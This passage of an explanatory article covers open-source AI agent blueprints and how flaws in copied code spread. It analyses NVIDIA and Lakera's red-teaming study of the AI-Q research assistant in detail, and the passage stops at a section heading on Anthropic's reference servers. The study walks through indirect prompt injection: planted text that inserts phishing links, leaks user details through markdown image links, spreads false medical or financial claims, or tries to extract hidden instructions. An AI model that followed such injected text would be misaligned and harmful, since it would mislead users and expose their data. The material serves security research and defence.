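# Open-source agent blueprints: security research on public code and the publication of its flaws

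## What agent blueprints are and why companies publish them

An agent blueprint is a working reference design for an AI agent, which a company or research group publishes for others to copy and adapt. It is normally a public code repository containing the program, the prompts, the connections to outside tools, the default settings, and instructions for running it. NVIDIA, the chip maker, keeps a catalogue of such designs. Amazon, Microsoft and Anthropic publish similar sample agents and reference code.

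Publishing a blueprint lets anyone run it on their own machine, fill it with invented data and attack it without touching a system that people depend on. Security researchers do this, and criminals can do it just as easily. A flaw that either of them finds may also exist in every live system built from the same design, and the publisher often has no list of those systems.

### What a blueprint contains

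The term "AI agent" has no agreed definition. In *Achieving a Secure AI Agent Ecosystem*, Nichols, Nevo and Greaves (2025) propose one for security work: a compound system that includes at least one large general-purpose language model, and whose elements work together towards goals, typically with some autonomy, memory and tools. They decided against defining agents by behaviour (planning, acting, remembering) because a program that plays Atari games would then qualify, although its risks are quite different. Their definition lets an analyst examine each part of the system and each connection between the parts. They concede that it leaves the boundary between the agent and its environment unclear, since whatever misrepresents the environment also changes what the agent does.

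Suppose an employee asks a research agent which of the firm's suppliers raised their prices last year. The program sends the question to a language model along with a prompt, the designer's standing instructions. The model outputs a request for the supplier contracts. A retrieval component then searches the firm's documents and adds the passages it finds to the next model call, a process usually called retrieval-augmented generation (RAG). If the contracts leave gaps, the model can request a tool, a function that the program runs for it, such as a web search or a database query. Memory stores the intermediate results, sometimes for use in later conversations. Unless someone changes them, default settings determine which model answers, which tools are on, who may connect and whether they must sign in first.

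A blueprint supplies a worked version of some or all of these parts. When NVIDIA (2024) launched its catalogue, each package included sample applications, reference code, documentation for customising it, and a Helm chart. A Helm chart is a set of installation instructions for Kubernetes, the standard system for running software across many machines. The first designs were a customer-service avatar, a screening workflow for drug discovery and a tool for extracting data from PDF files. The catalogue page, NVIDIA's *Blueprints*, now has 36 entries, some of which are not agents (one is a database engine).

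Three other kinds of software are easy to confuse with blueprints. A framework supplies general machinery and leaves the application to the developer. Microsoft's AutoGen, for instance, lets a developer define several agents that exchange messages, but doesn't determine what they are for. A software development kit (SDK) is a library for calling a vendor's services from one's own program, as the AWS SDK for Python does for Amazon's cloud. A finished product, such as Anthropic's coding agent Claude Code, is ready to use and stays under its maker's control. NVIDIA's AI-Q is a blueprint. It is a research assistant whose agents, tools and models a developer can change by editing configuration files. Vendors do not use these terms consistently, and software of one kind can be built on another. NVIDIA made AI-Q with LangChain's DeepAgents and its own NeMo Agent Toolkit, so a flaw in either could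 also affect AI-Q.

The main security difference is how fixes arrive. The maker of a finished product ships an update. Developers who use a framework or an SDK get a fix by moving to a newer version, and common tools warn them when the installed version has a known flaw. Copied blueprint code often has no such link to the original, so its new owner has to notice that the original has changed, work out whether the change matters, and merge it into code that may by then look rather different.

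### Why companies publish them

Vendors mostly promote blueprints as a way to build software faster. NVIDIA described them as a "jump-start" for developers in its launch announcement, and the consulting firms it quoted promised their clients faster projects. Blueprints probably do save developers time, but that does not explain why a company would pay engineers to write software and then give it away.

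The obvious reason for companies to publish blueprints is to sell other products. NVIDIA does not give this as its reason, but there is good evidence for it. The 2024 blueprints were free to download, but production use was through NVIDIA AI Enterprise, the company's commercial software platform. In the same announcement, Cisco, Dell, Hewlett Packard Enterprise and Lenovo offered NVIDIA-based hardware to run them on. NVIDIA's *Agent Ops* describes the blueprints as combining its NIM microservices (models packaged for deployment) with GPU components. One blueprint, *Safety for Agentic AI*, lists eight H100 or A100 processors as the minimum for hosting its main model. Cloud companies also earn money when people deploy their sample code. AWS's *Guidance Disclaimers*, which cover sample code from Amazon Web Services, warn that deploying it may incur AWS charges, though this does not establish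 why AWS publishes the code.

However, a blueprint can be only loosely tied to its publisher's products. NVIDIA states that developers can run AI-Q without a local GPU, and the blueprint accepts keys for models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google. This suggests that selling chips is not its only purpose. NVIDIA probably gains from wider use of agents in general, and gains most when the deployer picks the NVIDIA option at each step.

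Companies may also publish blueprints to get feedback, though the evidence for this is weaker. NVIDIA's AI-Q documentation includes a contributors' guide with a procedure for submitting changes, and its blueprint pages link to a form for reporting vulnerabilities. These channels show that the company is willing to receive corrections, but not how many it receives. NVIDIA's phrase "data-driven AI flywheel" refers to enterprises improving their own applications with feedback from their own users, not to feedback sent to NVIDIA.

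A published design can also help establish a standard. NVIDIA's catalogue includes a retail blueprint that implements the Agentic Commerce Protocol and the Universal Commerce Protocol, two sets of rules for purchases that AI agents handle. A working example makes a protocol easier to adopt, and whoever writes the example settles many details that the protocol leaves open. NVIDIA may want this influence, though that is an inference. Nichols and colleagues also make a public-interest case for shared designs. They call for a common reference architecture for agents, similar to the layered model that network engineers use, so that researchers have one vocabulary and can evaluate systems methodically.

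Vendors openly state the fourth reason, which is to show safer patterns. The safety blueprint shows developers how to test a model for weaknesses, train it further on safety data, deploy it, and filter its inputs and outputs while it runs. NVIDIA reports that this process raised one open model's content-safety score from 88% to 94% and its security score from 56% to 63%, with no measurable loss of accuracy. The security score comes from garak, NVIDIA's open-source scanner, which sends attack prompts to a model. It is the share of those probes on which the model performs above average, so it is a relative score rather than the proportion of attacks that fail. NVIDIA also tested a model rather than a complete agent with tools and private data. The seven-point gain on the vendor's own test is some evidence that the pattern helps, but it is not conclusive.

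Safety and sales motives are hard to separate. The safety recipe ends with the deployer running NVIDIA's packaged model behind NVIDIA's filtering software. NVIDIA's *NemoClaw for OpenClaw* likewise describes a stack, still in early preview, that puts the company's controlled runtime around the OpenClaw assistant. A company can sincerely want safer agents and also want them to run on its products. Readers can judge whether the design is sound without deciding which motive came first.

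### Cisco's specification without source code

Cisco, the network equipment maker, instead published a design without a program. Its Foundry Security Spec describes a system of agents that searches software for vulnerabilities, and Cisco's *An Open Specification for Agentic Security Evaluation* calls it a "blueprint spec". One document sets out eight core agent roles, five optional ones and roughly 130 functional requirements, each with its rationale. For example, one agent detects possible flaws, another validates them, and another tracks how much of the code the system has covered. A second document contains eleven principles, and Cisco says each records a real failure in its own production system. Foundry is a borderline case under the definition used here, which requires a blueprint to work when somebody runs it.

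Cisco says it withheld the code because its internal version depends on the company's own gateway to language models, its issue tracker and its private cloud. By its account, the code runs in only that environment and "would not transfer", but the design would. Techzine's *Cisco open-sources Foundry Security Spec for CISO-ready agents*, a trade-press report of May 2026, quotes a list of dependencies from Cisco's GitHub page that also includes the development platform and the company's scheme for rating severity.

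Cisco's stated reason is enough to explain why it published a specification instead of a finished tool. A specification is less useful to people who want to find vulnerabilities and exploit them, but nothing in Cisco's account suggests that this influenced its decision. Cisco also does not seem reluctant to publish code in general, since in March of the same year it introduced DefenseClaw, an open-source framework for securing agents (Cisco, 2026).

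Withholding the code would provide only modest protection. Cisco wrote the specification so that coding agents such as Claude Code and OpenAI's Codex could read it and build the system. Anyone with a capable coding agent and some patience can therefore obtain a working version, whatever their intentions.

Publishing a specification instead of code changes how flaws spread. Two organisations that build from the same specification will have different code, so a programming error in one system need not exist in the other. An error in the design itself, such as a missing check between two roles, would probably appear in both. The drawbacks are that nobody can test Cisco's implementation from outside and that each new implementation needs its own review. Cisco also wants users to add to the shared material, and it states this motive more clearly than the other vendors do. When Foundry's agents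 confirm a flaw that the existing detection rules missed, the system records the gap. Users can then turn it into a new rule for Project CodeGuard, a rule collection that Cisco donated to the Coalition for Secure AI, an industry body.

### From a copy to a derived deployment

A derived deployment is a live system built from a blueprint or a copy of one. The deployer is the person or organisation that runs it. NVIDIA's *Build and Run Secure, Data-Driven AI Agents* shows how quickly a developer can create one. The developer downloads a repository from AWS Labs, an Amazon collection of open-source projects, and runs an installation script. In 15 to 20 minutes the script creates a private network, a Kubernetes cluster and a search database in the developer's own Amazon account. The developer then runs a setup script and enters two access keys, one for NVIDIA's services and one for the web-search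 company Tavily. Another command builds the software images, and a last one starts either the document-search system alone or the full AI-Q assistant, which takes a further 25 to 30 minutes.

At this point the developer has something close to what security researchers call a private copy, which is an instance that runs in isolation with invented data and no real users. Only the developer's own machine can connect to the web interface. The system becomes a derived deployment when the developer loads the company's real documents and gives colleagues access. This requires new settings but hardly any new code, and the developer has to get those settings right just as the project starts to feel finished.

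Much of the security work falls into this gap. NVIDIA's deployment documentation covers enabling sign-in in one guide and security hardening in another. Spectro Cloud's *From blueprint to production* remarks that the getting-started pages make AI-Q look like a weekend project, while the page on production shows a much more complicated picture. Spectro Cloud sells software for managing such deployments, so it has an interest in making them sound difficult. For example, it says a managed database becomes a requirement, whereas NVIDIA's *Production Considerations* only advises deployers to consider one. Its general observation still seems fair. A quick installation keeps every unsafe default, meaning a setting that works as written but leaves the system open to attack unless the deployer changes it.

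An organisation may also copy a blueprint from another company's version rather than directly from NVIDIA. IBM has published a reference architecture that combines AI-Q and NVIDIA's RAG blueprint on an IBM hardware appliance, and NVIDIA provides a similar route for Oracle's cloud. If NVIDIA fixes a flaw, IBM may have to update its instructions, or AWS Labs its scripts, before the fix reaches the organisation that needs it. NVIDIA may know who holds the access keys for its services, but a key does not show which version of the blueprint the holder runs or what the holder has changed.

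Licences do little to close this distance. AI-Q carries the Apache License 2.0, a common open-source licence that lets anyone use, modify and redistribute the code, including commercially. People who redistribute it must keep the legal notices and mark the files they changed, but they do not have to tell the publisher or publish their modifications. The publisher gives no warranty. The licence helps researchers because it plainly allows them to run and take apart a private copy, but it may not cover everything in the package. In the safety blueprint, Apache 2.0 applies to the example notebook, while separate NVIDIA and Meta agreements apply to the software and the models, so researchers have to check the terms for each part.

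Many vendors add a warning to their blueprints. AWS tells users not to run its sample code in production accounts or on critical data, and makes them responsible for testing and securing it. This general wording also appears in the documentation of individual samples, as in AWS's *Security*. Two warnings on software other than agent blueprints are more informative. Intel's *Security Considerations*, written for a sample project, states that the code did not go through the security process Intel requires for production software, and that a production system would need changes. NVIDIA's *Security* notes for Audio2Face-3D, a service that works from audio files, make the end user responsible for patching, sign-in and access control in production.

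A label of this kind can shift responsibility, and at its best it gives the deployer an accurate account of how much checking the vendor has done. But it doesn't change the code, so an attacker who finds a derived deployment on the internet can still exploit any flaws it inherited. Customers may also never see the label. IBM calls its combined system "production-ready", a phrase that does not appear in the Apache licence, and an IBM customer may never open NVIDIA's repository. NVIDIA itself publishes guidance for running AI-Q in production, so it is hard to argue that the company could not have foreseen such use.

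### Flaws and how people report them

Prompt injection is text that makes a language model follow an attacker's instructions. It works because the model receives the designer's prompt, the user's question and any retrieved passages as one stream of text, and cannot reliably tell instructions from material it should only read. The injection is indirect when it arrives in a document, a web page or a tool result, so the attacker never has to talk to the agent. In the supplier example, a hidden sentence in one contract might be enough to make the agent send the other contracts elsewhere, if it has a tool that can send them. The exact text or code that carries out an attack is called the payload.

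Ordinary software flaws matter too, and there is an established system for recording them. A CVE identifier is a vulnerability's public catalogue number, made up of the letters CVE, a year and a serial number. It lets vendors, researchers and deployers be sure they mean the same flaw. The record normally names the product and the affected versions. Nichols and colleagues point out in their discussion of versioning that this works less well for agents, because an agent is a collection of interconnected systems and does not behave the same way each time. It works even less well for a derived deployment that has a new name and half of its original code.

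A CVSS score rates the severity of a vulnerability from 0 to 10, and 9 or above counts as critical. Advisories usually print the base score, which reflects factors such as whether an attacker can strike over a network, whether the attacker needs an account, and how much damage follows. It does not reflect how many systems have the flaw. A flaw scored 7 in a blueprint with thousands of copies could easily do more harm than one scored 9 in a program that nobody runs.

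Coordinated disclosure means telling those who can fix a flaw before telling the public, with an agreed publication date. The flaw is kept secret until then, a period called the embargo. The practice assumes that few people can fix the flaw and that the finder knows how to contact them, which is usually true of a finished product. The publisher of a blueprint can repair the original, but only the deployers can repair the systems actually at risk, and a message to all of them is hard to distinguish from a public announcement.

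Knowledge and tools are called dual use when they serve protection and harm equally well. Vulnerability scanners and detailed reports of successful attacks are dual use, and so are blueprints, which let attackers and defenders study the same prompts, tool lists and defaults. Nichols and colleagues note that attackers have an advantage, because defenders must watch every part of a system while an attacker needs only one gap. Because many deployments copy the same blueprint, one working payload may compromise many of them. One good repair may also protect them, if the deployers hear of it and install it in time.

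## NVIDIA's AI-Q Research Assistant: a vendor tests its own blueprint

In November 2025 NVIDIA published the results of an extended attack on one of its own blueprints, the AI-Q research assistant. Eight NVIDIA researchers worked with three from Lakera, a company that specialises in attacking AI agents to find their weaknesses. In *A Safety and Security Framework for Real-World Agentic Systems*, Ghosh, Simkin and colleagues (2025) describe running AI-Q in isolation, feeding it hostile text thousands of times and recording how each step handled it. They knew the code, could take measurements anywhere inside the system, and put no live system at risk. An outsider could have run a similar test on a private copy.

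Ghosh and colleagues wanted a new kind of test because they think CVSS severity ratings work well for ordinary vulnerabilities in an AI system but don't capture the harm an agent can do to its users. Letting a tool accept untrusted text may look like a minor flaw, but later steps may act on that text and cause serious damage. The researchers therefore propose placing an attacker agent, a defender agent and an evaluator agent inside the system, under a global agent that sets policy. They leave the global agent for future work, so their two experiments on AI-Q test only parts of this framework.

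### A pipeline with fixed steps

The researchers tested the first generation of AI-Q, which they call AIRA. The user first uploads documents, and the program stores them in a vector database, which finds passages by similarity of meaning. The user then submits a research question, which a language model breaks into smaller queries. The program searches both the documents and the web, and a summarising step turns the results into a first draft. A refining step runs further searches and adds what it finds. The last step formats the result as a report. All the summarising steps use the same model, NVIDIA's Llama 3.3 Nemotron Super 49B.

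These steps always run in the same order, and each loop repeats a set number of times. No model decides which tools to use. The researchers chose AI-Q partly because they could follow an attack from one step to the next without the agent changing its route. AI-Q also ranked first among models with search on the DeepResearch leaderboard, a public ranking of research assistants, in October 2025.

AI-Q's tools could only search and read, so an attacker who took control of the assistant could corrupt a report but could not make the assistant send an email or delete a file. The same hostile text could do far more damage in an agent that can make payments or change records, so the study's scores are a poor guide to the risk in such agents.

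### How testing by probes works

In security, red teaming means attacking a system with its owner's consent. Ghosh and colleagues named their version Agent Red Teaming via Probes. They explain it with the example of an attacker who wants a malicious link to appear in the final report. The obvious test is to put a poisoned document in the database, ask a question and look for the link. The link appears only if the search finds the document, a second program that sorts the results by relevance keeps it, and the summarising model follows the instructions inside it. If the link does not appear, the tester cannot tell which step stopped the attack. The search may never have found the document, in which case the tester has learned nothing about the model.

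The researchers skipped the first two steps by using an injection probe, a piece of code that intercepts the search results on their way to the summarising model and adds the attacker's text. The rest of the program then runs as usual. Evaluation probes measure the effect on the first summary, the refined summary and the finished report, so the tester can see where an attack disappears. The method resembles a unit test, which checks one component at a time, except that the component stays inside the complete application. It also saves effort, because when the search software changes, the tester does not have to write new documents that rank well.

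This convenience leaves part of the risk unmeasured. For an attack hidden in a document or web page,

P(attack succeeds) = P(hostile text is retrieved) × P(attack succeeds, given that the text is retrieved).

The study provides evidence about only the second factor. The first could be close to 1 when the attacker controls one of the few web pages on an obscure subject, or close to 0 when web search is off and the assistant searches only a vetted collection. Two companies with identical copies of AI-Q could therefore face very different risks from the same payload. The researchers deliberately left the first factor out, which seems right for comparing versions of a component, but it means the scores don't measure the chance that an attacker will compromise a live system. The first factor doesn't matter for direct attacks, in which the user types the hostile request.

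The researchers describe each test in a threat snapshot, which records where the hostile text enters, where to measure the effect, what the attacker wants, and how to score the outcome. To run the test, the tester adds a payload. Of the 22 snapshots, eight involved direct attacks. Four of these asked for information on methamphetamine production, and two asked for personal details, such as the phone numbers of Amazon employees. The other two tried to extract the assistant's hidden instructions and to turn it into a trading bot that issues buy and sell orders.

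The other 14 were indirect. The user made a harmless request, either for a report on cystic fibrosis or for an analysis of Amazon's 2023 results, and the hostile text arrived with the search results. The medical version of the assistant could draw on 43 scientific papers, and the financial version could draw on 92 documents, mostly company reports. Some payloads were meant to insert phishing links or code that would run in the reader's browser. Others were meant to make the assistant report false financial figures or claim that cystic fibrosis treatments do not work for Hispanic and African American patients. One was meant to make the hostile instructions copy themselves from each step to the next.

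Human testers wrote the first attacks for each snapshot, which confirmed that the goal was achievable. Lakera's automated attacker then produced variants, using a language model trained to write effective attacks and tools that rework known ones. The researchers preferred this to a public list of attacks because a payload that doesn't fit the application tends to fail for reasons unrelated to the agent's defenses, which makes the agent look safer than it is. They also rejected methods that need very many attempts, since AI-Q takes far longer to answer than a chatbot.

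The researchers used 21 attacks for each of the 22 snapshots, 20 adapted to the target and one baseline. They ran each one five times because a language model can respond differently to the same input. This gave 22 × 21 × 5 = 2,310 runs, and measuring each run at three points produced 6,930 scores.

Every score lies between 0 and 1, with higher numbers meaning more success for the attacker. A program could check whether a phishing link was present, or measure how closely the output matched a text that the attacker wanted to extract or reproduce. But 17 of the 22 snapshots needed a more flexible judgement, and for these the researchers used OpenAI's GPT-4.1, which could give a score of 0, 0.5 or 1. Because of the half marks, a mean score of 0.17 does not mean that 17% of attacks succeeded.

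### What the attacks achieved

Indirect attacks weakened between the first summary and the finished report, with their mean score falling from 0.38 to 0.17. Direct attacks did not weaken, and their mean score went from 0.42 to 0.44.

Ghosh and colleagues also report that the refining and final steps produced "a 68% and 65% reduction in risk" for indirect attacks. Reductions of that size would have lowered the mean risk score from 0.38 to about 0.04 (0.38 × 0.32 × 0.35), but they give a final score of 0.17, which is about 0.38 × 0.68 × 0.65. The percentages therefore appear to be the shares of risk that remained after each step. If so, the two steps reduced risk by 32% and 35%, about half the stated figures, and by about 55% in total.

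The claim that the pipeline amplifies direct attacks is also doubtful. The rise is only 0.02, and the researchers state elsewhere that the refining step reduced direct risk by 8%. That would put the middle score at about 0.39, which is hard to reconcile with a steady increase. A safer conclusion is that the later steps gave no overall protection against a hostile user.

The two kinds of attack probably behaved so differently partly because they had different aims. A stray link has no place in a report on cystic fibrosis, so a model that is improving the report may drop it. But if the user asks about drug production, that is the subject of the report, and each step develops it further. This explanation is incomplete, since false medical and financial facts would also suit their reports, yet these attacks scored comparatively low. The researchers mostly tried different goals through the two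 routes, so their results cannot separate the effect of the route from the effect of the goal. Several rounds of summarising may protect other agents less well.

The averages also don't show that 19 of the 22 snapshots had at least one successful attack. The exceptions were the attempt to extract the hidden instructions, the self-copying instructions and the false medical facts. The methamphetamine requests scored around 0.6 at every measuring point. The researchers conclude that the safety training of the underlying model did not carry over well to an agent with complicated prompts. They had also expected a strong reasoning model to be more resistant to requests for irrelevant links.

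Such links can leak data. AI-Q writes its reports in Markdown, a plain-text format that can include images stored on other servers. When a reader's browser loads an image, it sends the image's address to the server, and that address can contain private information. In one test, the injected text told AI-Q to include an image link with the user's email address and identification number filled in. AI-Q did so, using invented details that the researchers had supplied. It also gave the links their own section in the report, with a note that they had to stay in the final version. In a live system, an attacker could receive real details this way if the interface loads images from outside.

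As a simple fix, the researchers then added a rule to the prompt for the final step, forbidding links and off-topic text. They repeated the link tests and a similar test in which the attacker wanted a fixed phrase to appear. The average risk fell by roughly half, but the highest score stayed at 1.0 in every scenario, meaning at least one attack in each still succeeded completely.

A lower average success rate may not hinder an attacker much if they can try repeatedly. If a hypothetical payload works in 10% of runs, and the runs are independent, the chance that it works at least once in 20 reports is 1 − 0.9²⁰, or about 88%. Halving the success rate to 5% lowers that chance to 1 − 0.95²⁰, or about 64%. This matters for blueprints in particular because the 20 reports could come from 20 companies that copied the same design, and each company would see only one odd document.

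The test of the repair was also easy, because the researchers wrote the rule after seeing which attacks worked and then measured it on those same scenarios. They do not report further attacks designed to get around the rule, and they did not measure whether the reports became less useful. A research assistant needs to cite its sources, and a rule against irrelevant links might also remove good references. Ghosh and colleagues acknowledge this gap and call the results preliminary.

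### How far to trust the scores

GPT-4.1 scored most of the snapshots, so the researchers compared its scores with those of human labellers on a random sample of 99 finished reports. The scores matched exactly in 76.8% of cases, while GPT-4.1's were higher in 9.1% and lower in 14.1%. Counting neighbouring scores as agreement raises the match rate to 98%. The mean score was 0.30 from the humans and 0.27 from GPT-4.1, so the study may slightly understate how well the attacks worked.

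This agreement is close enough to tell a mean of 0.17 from one of 0.44, but not to support finer distinctions such as the 0.02 rise for direct attacks, which is smaller than the average gap between judge and humans. The sample is also small, so the 95% confidence interval for the rate of exact agreement runs from about 68% to 85%. The comparison covered only the finished reports, while the fall in indirect risk also depends on scores for the early summaries, where the judge may have been more or less accurate. The researchers checked judge-scored results by hand during development but do not give an agreement rate for the earlier steps.

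Help Net Security's *NVIDIA research shows how agentic AI fails under attack* uses the 76.8% figure to illustrate why several layers of guardrails matter. This misreads the figure, which describes how accurately the researchers measured the attacks, not how well any defence worked. The article summarises the study and adds no independent test of AI-Q.

Independent testing would be valuable because both companies have a commercial interest in the subject. NVIDIA publishes AI-Q and also offers NeMo Guardrails, which it describes as software for enforcing content safety and preventing jailbreaks (attempts to get a model to break its safety rules). Lakera offers Lakera Red, a product for testing agents. NVIDIA would like AI-Q to look safe, but both companies benefit when customers believe that agents need testing and protection.

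The study reports high scores for harmful content and successful attacks in most scenarios, so it does not read like an advertisement for AI-Q. NVIDIA's commercial interest may have had more influence on which remedies the researchers tried. They tested prompt rules and, in the second experiment, a filtering model. A deployer could also stop the image leak with ordinary code that refuses to load images from unknown servers, which would work whether or not the language model followed its prompt. The paper recommends sandboxes, tool permissions and strict checks on the format of requests, but neither experiment measured them.

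### A second experiment with layered defences

The second experiment tested only harmful content that the user requests directly. The researchers used DeepSeek-V3.1, a language model from China, to write 200 attacks in each of 11 categories, including weapons, harassment, hate and unauthorised advice, for a total of 2,200. Each request was framed around a real scientific subject, which makes it harder to recognise as harmful than a blunt request. One was for a neuroscience report that treats some ethnic groups as genetically inferior and proposes restricting their access to healthcare.

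They added two defences. The first was a set of rules, in the prompts for the summarising and refining steps, on what the model should refuse. The second was a guard model in the final step, a small language model used only to classify text as safe or unsafe. They chose Qwen3Guard, which has 0.6 billion parameters and comes from neither NVIDIA nor Lakera. This somewhat weakens the concern that the study was designed to promote the companies' own defences.

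Together, the two added defences cut the share of attacks that succeeded from 24.0% to 3.7%, a reduction of about 85%. Harmful content also spread to fewer steps of the workflow. The defences left more gaps in some categories, notably personal information and unauthorised advice. The headline figures compare no added defences with both together, so they do not measure each one's contribution.

This experiment used a different judge, gpt-oss-120b. The researchers chose it from three open models because it raised the fewest false alarms on a sample that people had reviewed. The three models agreed with one another only 66% of the time. The undefended success rate was 21% with Qwen3Guard as the judge and 24% with gpt-oss-120b, so the baseline depends little on which of these two is used.

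The paper confusingly defines the overall attack success rate as the percentage of attacks that the system detects or blocks. The researchers clearly mean the percentage that get through, since they use the figure that way throughout. Under the literal definition, the result would mean that the defences made AI-Q worse.

The 3.7% success rate probably understates what a determined attacker could do. Only 24% of the attacks in this experiment succeeded before any defence was added, whereas harmful requests in the first experiment scored about 0.6 on average. The two experiments used different requests, judges and scoring methods, so the numbers are not directly comparable, but the gap suggests that the second set of attacks was weaker. The researchers also do not describe rewriting those attacks once the defences were in place. Elsewhere in the paper they warn that a fixed set of attacks cannot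 prove that a system is secure, which applies to their own result.

The defences' effect on ordinary users is also unclear. The researchers conclude that defences can reduce exposure "without compromising utility", but their first experiment did not measure utility. For the second, they describe the loss in task completion as minimal and the extra delay as acceptable, without giving measurements of either. They also do not report how often the defences blocked harmless questions, although they acknowledge that guard models can do this.

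The second experiment included no indirect attacks, which for many deployers is the larger omission. A company can train its employees and discipline one who asks for a report on making drugs, but it has no such control over a stranger who plants instructions on a web page. The study's only defense against indirect attacks is the prompt rule from the first experiment, and some attacks got past that rule in every scenario tested.

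### What the researchers released

With the paper, the researchers published the Nemotron-AIQ Agentic Safety Dataset 1.0, which they say contains 10,796 traces. A trace is the full record of one run, including the inputs, the outputs and the exchanges with tools. The files use OpenTelemetry, a common format for recording what software does, so others can study them without running AI-Q or paying for the computing.

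The security part has 2,596 traces from runs without defences and 2,600 from runs with them. The content-safety part has 2,200 of each. Two further groups each have 400 attacked runs and 200 benign ones. Without the benign runs, a detector that flagged every run as an attack would look perfect. These figures add up to the stated total, but they do not match the experiments. The main security experiment had 2,310 runs, 286 fewer than the number of security traces without defences. The paper also describes security defences for only a handful of scenarios, not for a set of 2,600 runs. The researchers do not explain either difference, so anyone who wants to recalculate their results will first have to work out which traces belong to which experiment.

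The researchers did not release Lakera's attack generator, which the paper calls proprietary, and this limits what others can repeat. Others can use the published traces to check the scores, try another judge or train a detector, and they can build new probes from the public code. But a deployer who has changed the prompts or the model needs attacks suited to the new version, and must write them or find another tool. The repair is also harder to evaluate without the generator, because the most informative test would be to let the same attacker adapt to the repair. Withholding the generator may slow some attackers down, though the paper doesn't give this as a reason.

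Such records are in demand. *AgentDoG 1.5* (2026), a paper on training safer agents, notes that real traces are costly to collect and raise privacy problems. AI-Q's traces avoid much of the privacy problem because they come from a controlled test, but published work that reuses them is hard to find. Two related projects made their own data. *AgentDoG* (2026) presents a model that classifies an agent's whole sequence of actions as safe or unsafe, which its developers tested on a synthetic benchmark built with their own method. *BraveGuard* (2026) has a similar purpose, and its developers trained their detectors only on traces from OpenClaw, an assistant that operates a computer. They found that existing detectors, built for prompts and conversations, often missed unsafe behaviour in these longer records.

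The design of AI-Q may partly explain the lack of reuse. All of NVIDIA's traces come from one assistant that follows the same steps each time and can only read. A detector trained on them might learn patterns specific to that assistant and do badly on an agent that chooses its own tools. The traces seem better suited to studying how hostile text moves through a known sequence of steps.

Lakera later released part of the testing method as open-source software by contributing red-teaming tools to version 1.4 of NVIDIA's NeMo Agent Toolkit. The tools come with a sample target called Retail Agent. According to Lakera, each scenario combines a payload, a place to insert it and a test for success, much like the threat snapshots in the study. After a run, the developer gets a report with the average, lowest and highest score for each scenario. The range is useful because an attack that works only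 occasionally can look harmless in an average.

Unlike the AI-Q that the researchers tested, Retail Agent is a ReAct agent, in which the model alternates between reasoning about the task and calling a tool. The sample report measures only the agent's final response and uses no added defences. A developer can see that an attack succeeded but not where it gained or lost strength, which the AI-Q study did show and which was its most distinctive result. Lakera says that developers can add more measuring points to complex agents. It also advises them to add scenarios that match their own tools and to repeat the test after each repair, which is sensible because repairs tuned to a fixed list of attacks may do little against new ones. Lakera does not list its attack generator among the toolkit's features.

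### What changed in AI-Q afterwards

NVIDIA has changed AI-Q a great deal since the study, but there is no clear sign that the results prompted the changes. Neither the study nor the added prompt rule appears in NVIDIA's *Change Log*. The final entry for the first generation, version 1.2.1, covers a model upgrade and installation settings. According to NVIDIA's *AI-Q Research Assistant* catalogue page, the company last modified that generation's ready-to-run software packages on 23 October 2025, before the paper came out, and updated the installation chart in January 2026.

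NVIDIA could have fixed flaws before publication, or changed the source code without issuing new packages. SourcePulse's *aiq-research-assistant by NVIDIA-AI-Blueprints*, a third-party summary of the first-generation code, mentions a basic prompt filter but warns that it does not stop several common attacks, including hostile code that runs in a reader's browser, and that users must provide their own security in production. The summary does not date the filter, so it is weak evidence that NVIDIA responded to the study.

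Version 2.0 was a complete rewrite. It divides the work among an orchestrator, a planner and a researcher, and chooses between a quick answer and a longer investigation. It also adds ordinary code that cleans up the text of a report and compares its web addresses with those of its sources. This check may help with the malicious links, and it has an advantage over the prompt rule because it does not depend on a language model following instructions. However, a hostile page retrieved by the search is itself a source, so its address might pass. The change log does not describe the check as a security measure.

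NVIDIA built version 2.0 on the toolkit release that included Lakera's red-teaming example. This would have made a new round of testing fairly convenient, but the change log lists none. The old scores can't replace new tests, because version 2.0 no longer follows a fixed order of steps. Researchers would need to move the probes and write new snapshots.

The newer design also gives an attacker more abilities to misuse. The product, which NVIDIA now calls the Deep Researcher Agent, can run several researchers at once and, with the right settings, execute code in a sandbox, an environment that restricts what the code can reach. NVIDIA keeps the login details for data sources and the company's own documents outside the sandbox, which should limit the damage. But the assistant is no longer a read-only system, and one experimental sandbox option in the coming version 2.2 shares a single environment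 between jobs and, NVIDIA warns, does not isolate customers from one another. Version 2.0 could ask a person to approve the research plan before a long investigation, whereas the candidate for version 2.2 has a research mode without that step.

Version 2.2 will also offer optional guardrails, which bring AI-Q closer to the layered defences in the paper. According to NVIDIA's *Guardrails* documentation, a check can pass text unchanged, edit it or block it. AI-Q responds cautiously when a check breaks down, refusing the request if it was an input check and failing the run if it was an output check. But a check that a deployer has defined has no effect until the configuration attaches it to a part of the program. In the example configuration, the quick research path has no check of its own, though the checks around the whole workflow cover it.

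These checks also leave indirect attacks partly uncovered. They examine what the user writes and what the assistant answers, but the documentation does not list text returned by searches among the places they can guard. A poisoned web page could therefore reach the system's researcher agents, and the guardrails could catch its effects only when a guarded part of the program returned an answer. Ghosh and colleagues recommended filtering retrieved text as well, but warned that such filters can remove relevant material.

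AI-Q can search company documents through NVIDIA's separate RAG blueprint, which offers content filtering, topic limits and jailbreak detection. The deployer has to switch these guardrails on, and they do not work when the blueprint is installed with Helm charts. A system installed that way still searches documents, so its ordinary behaviour would not reveal that the guardrails are missing.

The rewrite also makes it harder for organisations that built on the first generation to merge NVIDIA's later fixes, because the two versions have different structures. These organisations can use the study to write their own fixes, or move to the new version and redo their customisation. Until then, their systems may still behave much like the one NVIDIA and Lakera attacked.

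## Anthropic's reference servers and kits: flaws in code that others copied

In November 2024 Anthropic introduced the Model Context Protocol (MCP), an open standard for connecting AI agents to outside tools and data. A program called a server provides access to a tool or data source, and it connects to a client inside an application such as Claude Desktop or the code editor Cursor. The server sends the client a list of the actions it offers. When the language model requests one, the client passes the request to the server, which carries it out and returns the result. Many of these servers run on the user's own laptop.

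Anthropic published kits and reference servers for the Model Context Protocol. Developers use the kits (SDKs in Python, TypeScript, Java, Rust and other languages) to build their own clients and servers. The reference servers are small finished examples, each of which connects an agent to one thing, such as a database or a folder of files. On the introductory page (README) of the code repository, the protocol's project lists seven servers that it maintains and thirteen that it has archived. The project describes them as educational examples, "not as production-ready solutions", and leaves it to developers to add the safeguards they need.

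A reference server fits the definition of a blueprint only loosely, because it is just one part of an agent. But people copy it as they copy blueprints, and it often controls the part of the agent that can do the most damage. It also comes as a ready-made package. A user names the package in the agent's configuration, and a standard command downloads and starts it. If the publisher releases a fix, package users can get it without merging any code.

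### The SQLite server: archived before the report arrived

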